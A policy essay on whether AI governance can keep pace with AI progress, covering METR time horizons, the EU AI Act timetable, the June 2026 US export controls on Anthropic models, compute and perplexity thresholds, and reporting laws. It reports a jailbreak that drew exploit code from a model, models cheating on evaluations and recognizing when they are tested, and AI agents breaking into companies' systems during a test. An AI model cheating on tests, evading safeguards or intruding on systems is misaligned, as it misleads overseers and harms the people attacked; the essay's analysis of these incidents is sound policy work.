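The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were less certain. It is less clear how much progress a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,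 although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples on METR's chart are therefore not equal amounts of progress, and describing AI's progress during a whole legislative process with a single growth factor hides this.

The strongest models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that its time horizon could have been about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR endorsed neither number.

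METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This matters for the claim that automated AI research will widen the difference in speed between AI development and institutions, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

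For governance, the calculation's biggest omission is that some rules go out of date faster than others. A law listing the tasks AI can't do would be out of date within months, but one requiring companies to report serious accidents could last for decades, because what counts as an accident doesn't change when the horizon is 600 times longer. The calculation shows how much the technology changes, but legislators still have to work out which rules depend on the part that is changing.

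### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The Act is a good test of whether a law ends up applying to the wrong generation of systems. The Commission's 2021 draft mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was still before the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The two then added rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023.

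The Act's duties take effect in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that already need safety approval |

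The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on the new dates in May 2026. More than six and a half years will have passed between the original proposal for the law and the first of these duties taking effect.

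This supports the claim that legislation is slow, but only partly supports the claim that slow legislation misses its target. The legislators noticed a new kind of system while they were working on the Act and changed it to cover that system, and the added rules took effect earlier than most of the original ones. It helped that the Act was unfinished when ChatGPT appeared. Had the EU passed it a year earlier, adding general-purpose models would have meant amending a law already passed, and the postponements suggest that this can take a long time even when only a date changes.

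### The export controls of June 2026

Some institutions act faster than the European Parliament. In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier AI company to withdraw its best models three days after their release.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the same section still provided for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which a licensing system would need. Just Security argued that a mandatory scheme would need either an existing statutory power or a new law, and that courts would quickly block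 one that had neither.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

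On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether this was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.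 A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had also tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but the government never published its own evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's test results to go on.

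Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to future models and to set up dedicated research teams (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

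OpenAI was affected too. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed the pre-release framework in early August and declined to publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. It remained unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The uncertainty about sharing could affect safety testing, since the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

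The government moved quickly on four of the five parts of readiness. It noticed a problem, decided what to do, and enforced the decision within three days, and it revised the decision within three weeks. Whether it understood the problem, the fifth part, is in dispute.

The Commerce Department could move that quickly because it already had the power to control exports, under a law Congress had passed years earlier for other purposes. The three days aren't directly comparable with the EU's 39 months, because the department was using an old power against one company while the EU was making a new law for a whole industry. Legislatures may well be too slow to respond to each new model, but they don't have to if they have already given someone else the authority to do so.

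Fable 5 was also easy to recall. It runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company could withdraw it from every user at once. In Collingridge's terms, the technology was still easy to control after release. That would not have been true if Anthropic had published the model for anyone to download, because no government can recall copies on people's own machines.

### What the speed cost

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, and asks what would make such a review legitimate. The events of the summer came up short on each of her questions:

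- **What makes a model subject to review?** The administration has published no threshold, so a developer can't tell in advance.
- **How long can a review last?** The order allows up to 30 days, but the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the clock starts and what happens when it runs out.
- **Who gets early access?** About 100 organizations did, and the government hasn't explained how it chose them.
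- **How can a company challenge a decision?** There is no defined appeal, and it is hard to contest a decision that comes without reasons.
- **What will the public learn?** The administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

These gaps matter most when people have reason to doubt the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June directive was about safety or an attempt to crush a disliked company. With a published standard, people could have checked whether Fable 5 failed it, which would help them tell a justified recall from an act of revenge.

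The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, goes further with a hypothetical in which an administration gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the think tank is a political opponent of this administration. But the arrangement would permit it under any president. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models only with mandatory disclosure and court review.

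The best defense of the administration is that it faced what looked like an emergency and that some secrecy is necessary. Publishing the government's exact tests would help companies train for them and help attackers see what the tests had missed. De Mooy answers that export controls have handled this problem for decades. The government has published technical limits, such as the strength of encryption that triggers a control, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

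This answer is convincing, and it means that the government didn't need secrecy to act quickly. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter on the same evening under a published standard, but nobody had written one. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said that "there's been no preparatory work, no hiring of experts," according to PYMNTS, and called the resulting system "almost vibes-based." He had served the other party, but the administration's own timetable supports his point about preparation. The Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic on June 12, and the framework that the June 2 order called for wasn't due until early August.

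### Whether society has more time than the laboratory

The argument from speed also assumes that institutions must respond as fast as laboratories produce new models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this assumption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society slowly, through a process that people can steer. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

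Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the difference between what AI can do and what people do with it. After a laboratory makes a more capable model, other companies build products on it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to buy those products, retrain staff and reorganize their work. The later steps depend on institutions and can take decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, existing regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm, over attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI.

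If they are right, the growth calculation uses the wrong doubling time. A rule about AI in hospitals has to keep up with how hospitals use AI, which may change far more slowly than METR's time horizon grows. METR's finding that models struggle with messy work and judgment fits this view. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

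The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the government intervened, three days after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that access to a model isn't the same as reorganizing a business around it. But De Mooy reports that the shutdown affected every customer who relied on the withdrawn models, and she counts universities, health systems and banks among the organizations that now depend on frontier models. Once an organization has connected its systems to a company's AI service, it can switch to the next model without the long rebuilding that factories needed to adopt electricity.

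AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. They build the models, know how to use them and don't need anyone's approval to start, so by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. METR judged that in February and March 2026 companies' internal models probably had time horizons of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for the best public models, according to Metavert. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

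Harm can also come from a model that nobody outside the company has adopted. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were taking a test. The companies they hacked had not bought or installed anything, so their caution about adopting AI did not protect them. Criminals can also adopt AI faster than most organizations because they don't have to wait for a procurement committee or a safety regulator.

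Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that ordinary security measures can limit such incidents and that defenders can use AI too. The July break-ins were serious but not catastrophic, and better-protected companies might have kept the agents out. This is a good reason to invest in security now, but a weaker reason to think there is plenty of time, because improving security at every hospital and water utility is the kind of slow institutional change their essay describes.

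The time institutions have to respond therefore depends on the harm. A labor ministry worried about AI replacing accountants can watch firms adopt it and adjust its policy over several years. An agency responsible for preventing AI-assisted break-ins may have only the weeks between a company's first internal use of a model and the first attack. It needs its legal powers, staff and published criteria in place before the company starts using the model.

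## What rules can specify and check

Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can write good criteria in advance for the dangers that worry them most. In Field and colleagues' interviews, this doubt came up in discussions of red lines, the limits that should trigger a strong response when an AI system crosses them. Interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. None of the three main objections depends on regulators being slow.

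### Three objections to red lines

Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 proposed that "no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This rule can be hard to apply. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, including code that helps build later versions of Claude. If an engineer approves a project but doesn't read every change, it is unclear whether a human has explicitly approved the improvement.

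Regulators can't measure the risk of runaway self-improvement directly, so they have to measure something that currently goes along with it, such as a model's score on a test of AI research skills, and set a limit on that. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The score can stop tracking the risk if developers find another route to the same capability, or if companies that must stay below the limit find ways to lower the score without lowering the risk.

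A threshold based on an exam score can become outdated within a few years. AI companies long used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to compare models. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A red line at 90% would have seemed cautious in 2020, but an ordinary commercial model would have crossed it five years later. A red line at 95% would have been useless, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

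A fixed limit can still be useful when it is a crude substitute for what legislators care about. Highway speed limits are crude in this way, since driving at 70 miles an hour is much more dangerous in fog than on an empty road. They work tolerably well because the relationship between speed and danger stays about the same from year to year. In AI, the relationship between any one measure and the danger can change within months.

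**Verification and enforcement.** A researcher at a frontier company expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare." One difficulty is that self-improvement has no clear boundary. Software has long helped to improve AI, for example through compilers, which translate code and make it run faster, so an inspector looking for self-improvement would find it everywhere. Some interviewees concluded that enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance.

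Whether they are right depends on how many people the inspectors have to watch. Bank examiners read banks' private records without turning the country into a police state, and inspecting five frontier AI companies wouldn't either. Watching everyone who can rent a few thousand chips would require much broader surveillance. The objection therefore gets stronger as dangerous systems become cheaper to build. It is also stronger for research inside a company than for a public release, which everyone can see.

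Interviewees worried that a red line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would come after the damage. A researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might reach almost any near-term threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal." Any limit set in advance would then look "pretty silly."

At least one proposed warning sign has already appeared without disaster. Field lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones that interviewees suggested watching, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both announced models that reached it. If a government had made this its red line, it would have had to stop harmless work or ignore its own rule, and ignoring the rule would have made its next one less credible.

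The harm from drawing a line too early depends on what happens when someone crosses it. If crossing it triggers a ban, a mistake could delay progress by years, but if it triggers a two-week inspection, the delay is two weeks. Regulators can therefore draw a line early if they make the response mild, whereas changing the response doesn't help when a line comes too late and the harm is permanent. One former frontier company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A fixed rule leaves no room for judgment, which also means nobody can negotiate an exception.

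### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly chosen to measure compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a company uses to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

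Compute has practical advantages. A company can count the operations used in training and estimate the total before training starts. California has its own compute threshold, and when the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions, it must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on at least the first two, whereas a test score doesn't exist until the company has built the model.

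The problem is that the capability a given amount of compute can buy keeps rising. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Its researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If a system needs *C* operations today, an equally capable one will need *C*/3^*t* operations after *t* years. For a system that starts exactly at the EU threshold:

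| Years later | Operations needed | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4% |

After two years, a company could build an equally capable system with a ninth of the compute, and the presumption would no longer apply to that system. More companies would also be able to build one. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the original training run would take 10,000 chips 29 days. Two years later, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable system in 32 days.

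The 2024 estimate gave a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Across that range, the system would need between about 3.6 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is below the threshold.

Software may now be improving faster than threefold a year. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had assumed much larger numbers. The disclosure suggests that software has improved faster than many people thought, though it doesn't provide a new annual rate. If the rate were tenfold a year, the system in the table would need only 10^23 operations after two years.

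McCandlish's figure is a problem for California's threshold of 10^26. Both the figure and the state's definition include the later stages of training as well as the first, so it seems possible to build a model at or near the 2026 frontier that isn't legally a "frontier model." The pseudonymous post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for any plan to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10^26, so the company itself is probably still covered.

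Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap in rules based on training compute. The smaller model acquires much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. One PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and sell distilled versions. A rule that counts only the smaller model's training would miss most of the compute behind its abilities. Counting the stronger model's training as well would require a company that distilled a rival's model to report a number it doesn't know.

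The training total doesn't include computation at run time. After training, a user can let a model reason for longer, have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, or run many copies as a team. The same model might fail to break into a bank's computers with a little run-time computation and succeed with a lot.

Compute also doesn't measure how well a model is protected. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would not capture the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

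The best defense of compute thresholds is that they only select the models that deserve a closer look. Under the EU threshold, the Commission can add a model that falls below it, a company can argue that a model above it isn't dangerous, and the Commission can change the number without a new law. A selection rule doesn't have to be very accurate if officials can correct its mistakes, though they can add a small model only if they know about it. Regulation then depends mostly on the closer look, which consists largely of tests.

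### What tests can establish

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one. If a model fails to write a working program for breaking into a power company, the testers may have phrased the request badly or given it too little time. Thousands of users will later have months to try other methods.

A model can pass even an ideal test and still be dangerous. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. At the 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a model with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 attempts (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar requests from criminals would succeed.

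This calculation assumes that the testers' requests resemble the criminals', but they may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It also warns that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Good behavior from a model that has recognized a test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

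Both weaknesses showed in 2026. Pre-release tests of Fable 5's safeguards missed a jailbreak that outside researchers found within three days. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that a regulator enforcing a 100-hour time-horizon limit could not have determined whether the model had crossed it.

A test before release may also come too late, because companies use models internally first. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test. Such tests need secure environments, which a rule about public release would not require.

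Tests are still worth requiring, because evidence of a dangerous ability is a good reason to hold a model back. A clean result is only weak evidence of safety, which is what tests are worst at establishing, so a licensing system should not treat it as proof.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids some of the problems with compute. He suggested that AI companies agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not exceed each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

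Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on November 30 by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ." They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

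Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word). Suppose the passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. For a passage of *N* words whose probabilities were *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ:

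perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that companies measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

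Perplexity is attractive because it measures a result of training, whereas compute is only an input. If a company finds a better algorithm, its models' perplexity falls even if it uses no more compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that perplexity has remained informative while many exam-style tests have become obsolete.

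OpenAI's figures show how hard it would be to choose a limit. The company published results for 13 models on computer code it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity in these results fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In January 2026, a limit set 0.156 below the current level would have looked about seven years away at the earlier pace, but it was one year away at the new pace.

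Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He supported the first point with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal reports these figures:

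| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, so a perplexity limit would not have detected it.

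In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would miss in this way. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would spend more on other ways of improving their models.

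*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the charge that perplexity is easy to game. A company could build a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Any competent auditor would notice this, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into pieces or trained its models to predict several words at once, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so.

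Larsen and colleagues also warned that companies under a cap would keep discovering better methods without using them. Capabilities could jump if the cap ended or someone broke it. They still supported the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argued that even a temporary slowdown would give people more time, and that companies could improve a flawed standard later.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness and asked for other measurements. Kaplan wanted a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposed placing outside auditors inside the companies.

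Kaplan's measures are closer to the actual danger but harder to check. The first two depend on tests, which models can cheat on. The third requires someone to judge how much of a company's progress came from its AI rather than its staff. OpenAI's measure is much simpler to calculate but would have let o3 through. This is the forecasting researcher's problem again, and combining several measures only partly solves it.

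### Reporting duties

Some researchers would rather have companies disclose what they are doing than have regulators guess where the danger begins. One nonprofit researcher told Field and colleagues, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines." The most common ideas were mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, more information about internal deployment, and meaningful human oversight.

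According to the study's abstract, almost all interviewees favored measures based on transparency. According to the main text, five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. These findings can both be correct, because a person can want transparency and fixed limits together. Field made a stronger claim in a later essay, that all interviewees agreed on the need for more visibility and more government capacity. In this group, transparency was very popular as an addition to other rules, but only a fifth clearly wanted it in place of fixed limits.

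California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The National Law Review explains that it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must:

- publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year;
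- publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, as Morrison Foerster (2025) notes.

California law requires all covered developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no safety standard. According to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with such risks. A company could in principle comply by publishing an honest account of weak precautions.

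*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups New York's RAISE Act with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

There is little evidence on how well SB 53 works. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and lets the government check their claims. It also generates evidence for later laws, so it partly addresses the evidence dilemma. But Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

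Duties to report incidents are also hard to specify. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries that follow from misuse of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and rogue AI that materially increases such a risk. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies in July without injuring anyone. Whether the law required a report depends largely on whether the break-ins "materially" increased the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to decide that.

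California has already proposed going beyond transparency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not law, and the governor presented them partly as an attack on the Trump administration.

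They could mean that disclosure wasn't enough, or that it worked as intended by giving the state reasons to act. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents, but it is unclear how many were revealed because of SB 53. With a power to cap self-improvement, the state would also have to define self-improvement, which the interviewees thought was very difficult.

### The case against acting early

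Some researchers worry more about a bad rule than a late one. The frontier company researcher who expected fixed thresholds to look silly also thought they could do damage: "we may be actively harming ourselves actually by banning future progress." A loss limit that stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 would have been such a rule. It would have imposed a burden without stopping the more capable model, and perhaps persuaded the public that someone had dealt with the problem.

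*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, supports SB 53. The foundation prefers disclosure to technical requirements because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior. It argues that rules based on reported incidents would address demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It still has doubts about the law's definition of a frontier model.

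This reasoning is convincing for harms that people can repair. If AI agents damage a few companies' systems, a legislature can study the reports and write a better rule the following year. The reasoning is much less convincing for a harm that might be permanent, because the first good evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Researchers who fear premature rules and those who fear late ones may agree about how bad regulators are at predicting AI, but disagree about how many of its harms could be repaired.

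Legislators can't count on being able to loosen a strict rule easily later. The EU needed months of negotiation just to postpone some of its own deadlines. An expiry date would help. If a threshold lapsed after two years unless the legislature renewed it, an outdated number would disappear by default, though companies would lobby hard before every renewal.

Another solution is to put the lasting duties in the law and let an agency change the numbers. A duty to report break-ins should stay useful, but a limit of 10^26 operations will probably become outdated. The EU allows the Commission to adjust its threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, with the first set due by January 1, 2027. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a recommended threshold becomes too high by another factor of three for each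 year the legislature spends considering it.

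## Whether governments have the expertise and information

An agency with the power to change a threshold also needs people who understand AI and facts about what companies have built, so that it can decide what the new threshold should be. People who complain that governments "don't understand AI" often confuse a lack of expertise with a lack of information, but a government can lack one and have the other.

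Governments need both technical expertise and information from AI companies, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A government could hire 200 excellent machine-learning engineers who can read test results and spot a badly designed experiment, but if a company has told nobody about a model it is training, they will know no more about that model than a newspaper reader does. If another government made companies hand over all their records to an office of three lawyers, the lawyers would probably miss an entry showing that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's server.

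Gaining expertise makes it easier for a government to get information, and vice versa. Engineers know which records to ask for, and good engineers are more willing to work for a government that can show them unreleased models.

### Staff, money and pay

The best-known government bodies with technical AI staff are in London, Washington and Brussels. Their powers are very different.

| Body | Main work | Power over companies | Size |
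|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies their risks | None; companies give it access voluntarily | £100 million for the team that became the institute (2023); more than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and develops standards within the Commerce Department | None of its own; it works through agreements with companies | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) |
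| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 | More than 140 staff planned (2024) |

These figures come from different years and give only a sense of scale. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, while $10 million would pay about 33 engineers $300,000 each for a year, with nothing left for computers. The EU's figure also includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the number who could evaluate a model themselves is well below 140. The EU can compel companies to hand over information but has fewer people to read it than the UK, whose large group of testers has no such power.

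Governments struggle to hire AI experts because companies pay much more. US law capped most federal salaries at $195,200 in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus stock. The UK institute advertised up to about £145,000 for senior technical staff, which is high for the British civil service but still well below what the companies offered.

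Governments have nevertheless hired some very good researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the UK institute. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Neither government could have matched a company's offer, so the work must have helped attract them.

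US federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with the lender still paying part or all of their salaries. The scheme excludes for-profit companies, which avoids a conflict of interest but also excludes many of the people with recent experience of training frontier models.

A few dozen strong researchers may be enough to check a model, since checking takes much less work than building. They are unlikely to be enough if several companies release new models every few months and each model needs tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Australia will soon face this problem, because its government plans a new AI regulator and wants its existing AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the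 Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest in more jobs for its members, but the question is fair, since a team that can tell when to impose penalties takes years to build.

### What researchers think policymakers understand

There is little direct evidence that AI researchers consider policymakers ignorant. The sharpest remark in Field and colleagues' interviews was about academics. A researcher at a frontier company found it ironic that they seemed "less clued in than many people in the general public or even politicians." The word "even" suggests that he didn't expect much of politicians, but he still thought they were better informed than some of his fellow researchers.

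He was talking about AI that improves itself, so by "clued in" he may partly have meant sharing his worries. A senator who has read one alarming article would then count as clued in, while a professor who has studied the obstacles for twenty years might not. Neither would necessarily be able to judge whether a company's test results were sound.

Legislators don't need technical expertise themselves, but they must have access to experts and listen to them. Few legislators could inspect a jet engine, but flying is still very safe because they fund an aviation agency that employs people who can.

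### What government testers have found

Government testers have found problems that companies missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had its own security staff and a strong incentive to find these problems first, so this is good evidence that a government team can do high-quality work.

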